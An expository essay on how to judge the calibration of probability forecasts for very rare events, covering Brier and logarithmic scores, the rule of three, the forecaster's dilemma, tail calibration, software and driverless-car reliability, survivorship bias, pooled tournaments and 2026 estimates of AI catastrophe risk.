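# Assessing the Calibration of Judgments About Events That Almost Never Happen

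## What does it mean for a judgment about a rare event to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain. Her calibration is easy to check because the outcome of each forecast is known by the next evening, and she makes a thousand forecasts in a few years. Engineers, insurers, intelligence analysts and people who study artificial intelligence also state probabilities, but many of theirs concern disasters that have happened once or twice, or never, so there are too few outcomes to check them against. Because governments and companies still act on these judgments, researchers have looked for other ways to assess them. They pool many people's judgments, test experts on questions with known answers, study near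 misses, or plant artificial cases to see who catches them.

### Calibration, discrimination and scores

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every probability p, the event happened on 100·p percent of the occasions when the forecaster stated p. Here is an invented record of 2,000 forecasts, grouped by stated probability.

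| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% |

This forecaster does very well in three rows and badly in the top one, where events happened three times as often as she said. The top row is the only one that matters to someone who wants her opinion on catastrophes. The error barely shows in her overall average, because she expected 390 events in total and 410 happened.

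Nothing in the table refers to the "true" probability of any event. The check compares forecasts with outcomes, so it works even if true probabilities do not exist. Dawid (2018) stresses this in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what it can mean to give one person or one case a probability. He also shows that the check can be easy to pass. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one who says 0% or 100% and is always right.

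Those two differ in discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Discrimination is usually shown with an ROC curve, which plots the hit rate (the share of events with forecasts above a threshold) against the false alarm rate (the share of non-events with forecasts above it) for every threshold. Only the order of the forecasts affects the curve. If a well-calibrated forecaster divides all her probabilities by ten, her discrimination stays the same, but her forecasts are now ten times too low. An expert may therefore know which of two dangers is more likely without knowing whether the probability of either is 1% or 0.01%.

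A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. It assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast x and outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if a judge gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. The two common rules are the Brier score, (x − y)², and the logarithmic score, which is −ln(x) if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not.

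A forecast of 1% receives a Brier penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and 0.99² = 0.9801 if it does. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 and −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61. If the event actually happens one time in a hundred, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten. Yet her expected Brier penalty is 0.00998, less than 1% worse than the 0.00990 expected for a forecaster who says 1%. Her expected logarithmic penalty is 0.070 against 0.056, which is 25% worse.

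So choosing a score means taking a view on how much a tenfold error in a small probability matters. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the logarithmic rule because it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He may be right when little is at stake, but for catastrophes the difference between 1% and 0.1% is often the whole dispute. The logarithmic rule is awkward at the extreme, though. In a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts received an infinite penalty under this rule because the agency had assigned zero probability to something that then occurred. The same forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score.

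Statisticians can split a mean score, where lower is better, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. Someone who always gives the base rate (how often events of this kind occur among the relevant cases) has no miscalibration and no discrimination. When events are rare, this strategy gets a very low score, so a low score alone is poor evidence of skill.

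### Events that recur, events that never have, and extinction

All of this requires known outcomes. Serious reactor accidents are rare, but many reactors run for many years, so a record builds up. A single entry in that record settles little. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a meteorological study of heavy rain forecasts, points out that a probability other than 0% or 100% cannot turn out strictly correct or incorrect, so judging the forecasts takes many cases. Even a full year of forecasts provided little evidence about the heaviest downpours. The next section works out how many cases are needed.

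When outcomes are scarce, people tend to judge forecasters only on the occasions when disaster struck, which rewards those who always predict calamity. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster, who made the best possible use of the available information, with an "extremist", who added a large constant to every ideal forecast. Over all the cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large, at 2.51 against 0.64. Over the most extreme 5% of observations, however, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. The paper's examples include the economists who became famous for having foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted, and Italy's Supreme Court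 upheld the acquittal in 2015.

A catastrophe caused by AI is a harder case because there is no record of one. A forecaster can only borrow a base rate from other events, and must decide which events are similar enough. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it arises even where data are plentiful. Dawid uses the example of estimating the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. The answer depends on whether Sam is compared with men of his age, with smokers of his age, or with smokers of his age who exercise, and adding more details shrinks the group until only Sam is left. With AI, people disagree about whether any group is relevant in the first place. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject every candidate they consider, including past accidents that caused mass deaths, because they think none bears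 on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a reason not to derive a probability from past frequencies, but it does not show that all probabilities are equally bad, and a forecast of AI catastrophe with a clear definition and a deadline will still eventually resolve.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made political forecasting testable by asking precise questions with set dates and waiting for the outcomes. The economics writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of everyone. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only because either outcome could be recorded, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. However long we wait, the record will therefore give a perfect score to a judge who said 0% and penalize one who said 10%, whichever of them reasoned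 better. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma.

### What different judges assert

Forecasters are the simplest judges to describe because they state a probability, and the definitions above apply to it directly. Two other kinds of judge also matter for AI, but their claims take a different form.

A red-teamer is a person or system that searches for failures in an AI system before others meet them. Suppose a team spends three weeks trying to make a model give instructions for a weapon, finds twelve ways, and reports that the developer can now release the repaired model. The twelve findings are facts, but the report also rests on an unstated judgment about how many ways the team missed and how often users will run into them. That judgment can have a calibration record like any other, if somebody later counts what the team missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025)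 makes the forecast explicit and tries to predict rare outputs of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

A monitor watches ongoing activity and flags what looks dangerous. Its verdict on each case is usually yes or no, with no stated probability to calibrate. Weather services issue both yes-or-no warnings and probabilities, and *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses separate measures for the two. The main measure for warnings is the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It equals 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for random or constant ones, and it does not depend directly on how common the event is.

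Because the score doesn't depend on how common dangerous cases are, it is useful for comparing monitors but misleading for anyone who has to act on an alarm. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an excellent score of 0.94. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, a million cases contain ten dangerous ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. An operator who treats each flag as probably true is badly miscalibrated, however well the monitor separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

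### The estimates of 2026

Recent forecasts of an AI catastrophe show why calibration matters for rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, questions a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the May and June 2026 round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe meant that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The same paper introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts by leading language models, which are updated every week according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of its four models for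 nearly the same event was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

Other estimates are far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave each of 18 a probability above 10% of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practice continues. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Harford takes this remark as his starting point. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton added that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

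| Source | Whose judgment | What counts | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AIRO, four language models | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
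| Saeri and colleagues | Delphi panel | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
| Harford | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Scribner | Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", without a fixed meaning | None given | 10–20% |

Much of the gap between the two expert panels comes from the different thresholds in the third column. LEAP's threshold of ten percent of humanity is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's, and the Delphi study also counted a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths. LEAP's question about a smaller harm also uses the $100 billion threshold. Its experts gave that harm a 62% chance by 2050 and placed about a quarter of that chance before 2031, which gives roughly 15%, similar to the Delphi figures. Saeri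 and colleagues make the same point about thresholds in their Delphi study. They also report means, which a few very worried participants can pull upward, while LEAP reports medians. They describe their numbers as a summary of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Hubinger and the LEAP experts disagree about the risk itself, not just about definitions. If everyone dies, more than 10% of people have died, so extinction cannot be more probable than the LEAP catastrophe over the same period. Yet Hubinger gives extinction at least five times the probability that the LEAP experts give the broader event, and in less than half the time. For other individual figures, we cannot tell whether the disagreement is about the risk or the definition. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a "catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute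 cites him for a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

Waiting until 2030 will not settle the dispute. If no catastrophe happens by then, the forecaster who said 0.3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.000009 and the one who said 10% receives 0.01, but the second can fairly reply that she gave a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

### Two tests for any substitute

Since there is no direct check, any substitute must meet two conditions. It must compare stated probabilities with observed outcomes on some set of test questions, and calibration on those questions must carry over to the catastrophe. Much current work does not meet the first condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, lists resolved forecasts among the things still missing from the neighbouring field of AGI forecasting.

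*Scalable Delphi* (2026) meets the first test but does not settle whether it meets the second. It used language models as a panel of risk experts. To check the panel, the researchers took benchmarks of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, hid one agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.9 or better for the two strongest models, and the average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

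That is real calibration, measured on real answers, but it may not carry over to the harm that such agents might do outside a benchmark. Dawid shows that forecasts can be calibrated over a whole sequence but not on a subset of it. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but not on the odd days. Questions about catastrophe are also a subset, selected by the features that make them hard. The same error also matters more when the event is rare. An error of 1.6 percentage points is small for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it is five times the probability that the LEAP experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030.

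## How many outcomes would it take to expose a miscalibrated judge?

Suppose a forecasting office announces every January that some catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening that year, and a hundred years pass without it. If the true chance were 1% a year, there would still be about a 37% chance of a century without the catastrophe, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether the office's estimate was right or ten times too low.

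### What quiet years rule out

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. The 95% means that if the probability were any higher, fewer than one in twenty runs of n trials would contain no events. It does not mean that the probability has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, which would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

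A hundred years without an event are therefore consistent with annual rates of up to 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such years, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

A few events do not help much either. The forecaster in the invented table above expected 10 events in 1,000 forecasts and saw 30, a gap that luck almost never produces. In 100 forecasts, she would typically have seen three events instead of one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or more about 8% of the time, so a threefold error can easily go undetected in 100 forecasts.

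### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 1% every year and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. These numbers are close to those in the present dispute about AI. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year if the risk is constant, and the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 comes to slightly under 0.1% a year, though for a broader event.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcomes favour one judge over the other. It is the probability that one judge gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. The optimist gives a quiet year a probability of 0.999 and the pessimist gives it 0.99, so a quiet year improves the optimist's odds by a factor of only 1.009. A catastrophe improves the pessimist's odds by a factor of 10. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying these factors. Each quiet year adds 0.00905 to the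 optimist's score, each catastrophe adds 2.303 to the pessimist's, and odds of 20 to 1 require a lead of ln 20 ≈ 2.996.

If the pessimist is right, her lead grows on average by 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141 a year, so she needs about 213 years to reach 2.996. If the optimist is right, his lead grows on average by 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 ≈ 0.0067 a year, so he needs about 445 years.

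Actual histories would vary widely around these averages. The optimist reaches 20 to 1 after 331 years without a catastrophe, but a single catastrophe in that time cancels the evidence from 254 quiet years. One catastrophe favors the pessimist by only 10 to 1, so she needs at least two to reach 20 to 1, and two are enough only if they fall within about 180 years.

Waiting until 2050 hardly helps. Twenty-four years without the event would favour the optimist by only 1.24 to 1, so an observer who began undecided would then give him a 55% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that the years are independent, and the evidence would be weaker if their outcomes shared causes.

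### What the scores do with small probabilities

No scoring rule can add information that the outcomes lack, but the choice of rule determines how much a given error affects the score. These are the penalties for a single forecast.

| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
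| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹² | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.82 |

The gap between two judges' total logarithmic penalties equals the sum of logarithms in the example above, so the logarithmic score uses all the evidence that separates them. Lerch and colleagues make a related point with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about the most powerful statistical tests. The lemma suggests that a test to determine which forecaster is better should use the plain logarithmic score, even when extreme events are the main concern.

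The Brier score works reasonably well for comparing a pessimist and an optimist who each repeat the same number every year. One catastrophe offsets 181 quiet years under the Brier score, compared with 254 under the logarithmic score. The Brier score works badly when a record mixes small probabilities with ordinary ones, as in most forecasting tournaments. Saying 50% when the truth is 60% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, over a hundred times as much as the earlier example of saying 0.1% when the truth is 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the two mistakes add 0.020 and 0.014. A forecaster could therefore win a tournament on the Brier score even if every small probability she stated was wrong by a factor of ten.

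The two scores differ in the same way when the unlikely event happens. The Brier score penalizes forecasts of 1% and one in a million almost equally, while the logarithmic score penalizes the second three times as heavily as the first. But this makes the logarithmic score depend heavily on luck. If an event given a 0.1% chance happens, the penalty equals that of 6,900 forecasts at 0.1% where the event doesn't happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes a thousand forecasts at that level has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such event, and her rank may depend mostly on whether she does.

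The percentage of correct forecasts is worse than either. In 1884 John Finley, a weather forecaster in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur. He was right in 28 of the 100 cases where he predicted a tornado and 2,680 of the 2,703 where he predicted none. That made him correct 96.6% of the time, but the geologist G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

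Finley was nevertheless the better forecaster. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the other occasions. This gives him a Peirce skill score of 0.52, compared with 0 for always forecasting "no". The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the score that same year in response to Finley's results.

### Judging only the disasters

Quiet outcomes need to be scored even though they provide little information, because scoring only the disasters can favor a forecaster who exaggerates the risk. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a calibrated judge says 1% on each of 100 occasions, an alarmist says 90% each time, and one disaster occurs. On the disaster alone, the judge's Brier penalty is 0.98 and the alarmist's is 0.01. Over all 100 occasions, the judge's total is 0.99 and the alarmist's is about 80.

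The simulation by Lerch and colleagues described earlier shows how an "extremist" can win in this way even when the ideal forecast has no fault. Each observation was the sum of a part the ideal forecaster knew and a part nobody could know, which supplied two-thirds of the variance. Observations were extreme largely because the unknowable part happened to be large, so selecting extreme observations made the ideal forecaster look timid. When the observation was 2, the ideal forecast averaged 0.67, which was 1.33 too low. The extremist, who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, averaged 3.17, which was only 1.17 too high.

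*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a supermarket, where someone questions the demand forecast only when the strawberries sell out by midday. The paper also shows that sorting past forecasts by outcome introduces a bias, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

The remedy is the ordinary calibration check, which sorts cases by forecast instead. An alarmist fails this check, but it requires the hundreds of uneventful cases that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted scoring rules, which remain proper and keep every case but give more weight to forecast performance at the extremes.

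### Forecasts of how bad it could get

Many disaster forecasts give a probability for every possible amount of something, such as rainfall, financial losses or deaths. The tail of such a forecast covers the largest amounts. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules can fail to detect even enormous errors in the tail.

Suppose very large numbers are practically impossible in a forecast of annual deaths from some hazard. Replacing one millionth of it with a forecast in which they are merely unlikely makes the tail as heavy as replacing the whole forecast would. Far enough out, the original forecast contributes almost nothing, so the small addition determines how fast the probabilities fall. The expected score hardly changes, because it averages over all outcomes, and a smaller addition would change it even less. Brehmer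 and Strokorb show that a proper score can fail to reveal arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. Weighted scores have the same weakness.

This theorem does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, where a proper score does separate 1% from 0.1%, but only after many trials. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both problems among the limits of its evaluation. Forecasts with similar expected scores may have different tails, and even a suitable score can need a large sample when events are rare.

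Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose to check the tail directly. They choose a high threshold, such as 50 millimetres of rain in a day, and make two comparisons:

- **Occurrence.** Add up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding the threshold, and compare the total with the number of days that exceeded it. If the probabilities add up to 20 and 40 days exceeded 50 millimetres, the ratio is 2 and the forecasts were too low by half.
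- **Severity.** Look only at the days above the threshold, and ask by how much they exceeded it. If the forecasts were right, the excess should be larger than the forecast's median excess on half of those days, larger than its 90% mark on a tenth of them, and so on.

A forecast is tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the excesses follow the forecast pattern. A forecaster can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. She can also pass the usual calibration check over all outcomes but fail in the tail, because errors that cancel out over all days may not cancel out on the worst days.

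A forecaster can pass a calibration test without being skilled. In one simulation with a million observations, a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution was tail calibrated. Allen and colleagues could detect her ignorance only after they split the cases into three groups based on information she had not used.

This method suits rain because rainfall is measured in millimetres and occurs on thousands of days, so even a high threshold leaves enough days above it. The LEAP experts' forecast of 2% by 2050 will produce only one outcome. Its occurrence ratio will be 0 if nothing happens and 50 if the catastrophe occurs, and we won't be able to tell from either number whether 2% was a good estimate.

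### How engineers ran into the same limit

Engineers have had to deal with this arithmetic for decades because regulators require some machines almost never to fail. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

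Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

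Engineers could also try to extrapolate from the bugs already found, since each repair makes a program more reliable. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to fix 23 bugs to get close to its reliability target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a person who starts from a certain kind of complete ignorance and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. Her probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so she should give it a 50% chance of lasting as long again. For a catastrophe that has not happened in a hundred years, the same formula gives a chance of about 1% that it will happen in the next year. That chance falls to 0.1% only after 999 years without the catastrophe.

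An engineer who wants to be more confident than her test alone can justify has to rely on what she believed beforehand. In one of their examples, she needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, so she must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. Similarly, when someone calls a catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand risk because a century has passed without one, most of the basis for that judgment is something other than the century's record.

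A good past record of the method used to build a system is not enough to show that the system will almost never fail. If the method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer who started out ignorant of its success rate should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance that the next one fails is still about 8%.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and held to their main conclusion. Fast computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much an engineer can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Some engineers whom they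 respect would stop using probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because the public learns something true even from a probabilistic argument that yields only weak confidence.

Driverless cars are the best test of these calculations, because the miles have since accumulated. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they were no worse. This is the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and other questions would take even longer to answer.

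| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers (with an 80% chance that the test detects it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

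The middle row requires about 96 deaths. An estimate accurate to within 20% takes roughly a hundred occurrences, whatever the event.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, almost exactly the minimum in the first row. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. It does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Far fewer miles were enough to detect a difference in injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer of them after about 50 million miles.

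A contributor to a system safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if only its mileage were known. Nobody builds such a car without many precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. The objection is fair, but it does not make the miles more informative. The contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

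### Survival as a biased record

The record for extinction is also biased, because only survivors can inspect it. If forecasters on a million planets say every year that their species has a 1% chance of dying out that year, and they are right, about 366,000 of the planets will still have inhabitants after a century. Each surviving forecaster will have made a hundred 1% forecasts without an extinction. The other survivors would conclude that the forecasts were too high, and they would conclude the same if the true rate were 5%.

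*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how survivors underestimate such dangers. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe and Q the probability that humans survive it. Among the histories that still contain humans, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is about 9%, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would put it at less than a fifth of its true value. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no living observer would find one in their past. A possible close call is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative hypothesis reduced humanity to about a thousand people.

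Survival may still be evidence about the risk. The probability of surviving a hundred years is 37% if the annual risk is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. These probabilities are the same even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this with a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed a hit, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

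The opposing view takes it as given that somebody is alive to ask the question. Some planets have survivors under either rate, and every survivor looks back on a century without extinction, so the observation is equally certain in both cases and favours neither. Those who treat survival as evidence can answer that the lower risk leaves 905,000 inhabited planets instead of 366,000, which restores the 2.5 to 1 ratio. The dispute therefore depends on whether a hypothesis gains support by implying that more observers exist. If it does, survival is ordinary evidence, though weak over a century; otherwise, the record of survival is worthless for this purpose.

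*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that giving more weight to universes with more observers does not have the reassuring effect people expect. It defends the doomsday argument, which starts from the number of humans born so far, not the record of survival. If humanity were going to last very long, we would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live, so a shorter future is more likely than we would otherwise think. The paper concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to reject that figure.

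Some researchers have looked for evidence that survivorship does not distort. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* responds to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Observers could only ever find that their planet has survived, so the paper relies on the date the Earth formed rather than on the billions of years it has lasted. If cosmic catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough for observers to evolve before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed relatively late, and the paper uses this to derive an upper limit of about one such catastrophe in a billion years. The limit covers only dangers unrelated to human activity, so it offers no reassurance about AI.

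How much survivorship distorts the record depends on how the question defines the catastrophe. The LEAP experts' question is about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave nine-tenths alive to record it, so the distortion is barely present. Hubinger's forecast is that AI could kill everyone, and the distortion there is complete because no one would be left to record the event.

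## Does pooling across people and questions supply enough outcomes?

Nobody forecasts catastrophes for long enough to build a useful record alone, so researchers combine records. They can collect many people's judgments about one event, or judgments about many different rare events, but only the different events add outcomes. If a thousand experts forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030, there will still be only one outcome to check their forecasts against.

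Suppose 100 forecasters each assign a 1% probability to the same 300 independent rare events. This produces 30,000 forecasts but only 300 outcomes. If 1% is right, three of the events should happen on average, and any number from 0 to 7 is unremarkable, because more than 7 would happen only about 1% of the time. This test often can't distinguish 1% from somewhat higher probabilities. If each event had a 2% chance, the count would still fall between 0 and 7 about three times in four, and with a 3% chance it would do so about one time in three.

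Suppose five of the events happen. The spreadsheet then contains 500 forecasts that came true, against an expected 300. An analyst who mistook the 30,000 rows for independent trials would put the gap at more than eleven standard deviations and call the forecasters badly miscalibrated. But five or more events would happen by chance about 18% of the time even if the forecasts were well calibrated. Adding forecasters doesn't add outcomes, though it does show how much people disagree, and their combined forecast may be more accurate than most individual ones.

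### Outcomes that share causes

Even 300 is too generous if the events are related. Suppose n questions come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of ρ. They then measure a frequency only as precisely as a smaller number of independent outcomes would, called the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. For n independent outcomes with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The spreadsheet is the extreme case because all hundred forecasts of a question share a single outcome. Here m is 100 and ρ is 1, so the 30,000 rows are equivalent to 300 independent outcomes.

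Weak correlations also greatly reduce the effective sample size. If two events each have a 1% chance, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one happens, the chance of the other rises to about 2%. If every pair of the 300 questions had this correlation, they would be worth about 75 independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind could never raise this number above 100, because n_eff for a single group approaches 1/ρ as the group grows.

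Real events often have much stronger links. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) uses national borders and countries' nuclear status because these political variables rarely change. But the collapse of the Soviet Union left fifteen states where there had been one, and a forecaster who missed the collapse would have missed all the new borders together.

### Experts and tournaments

Tetlock's first large study collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Gardner. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The smallest answer above zero was therefore 10%, so an expert who believed 1% could not record it. The study shows that experts dismissed too many possibilities, but it provides no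 evidence about stated probabilities between zero and 10%.

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on only 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

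The forecasters did worse when they were nearly sure. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so the alternatives, which they had given a 5% chance, happened twice as often as they expected. They were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and 16% of those were wrong. These about 38,600 forecasts covered at most 344 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could account for many of the errors.

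IARPA also left out questions that looked too easy, meaning those it judged to have a chance below 10% or above 90%. A forecaster who said 1% in this tournament was therefore disagreeing with the people who had chosen the question. Errors in such forecasts show what happens when someone is very confident about a hard question, but recognizing how rare a rare event is takes a different skill. The record covers forecasts down to about 5%, plus forecasts of zero, and only for questions of this kind.

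The same limit applies to superforecasters, whom the project picked each year from the top 2% of its participants. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate, so superforecasters can evidently make finer distinctions than that. But the comparison used the Brier score, which barely changes when a forecast moves from 1% to 0.1%, so it provides little evidence about very low probabilities.

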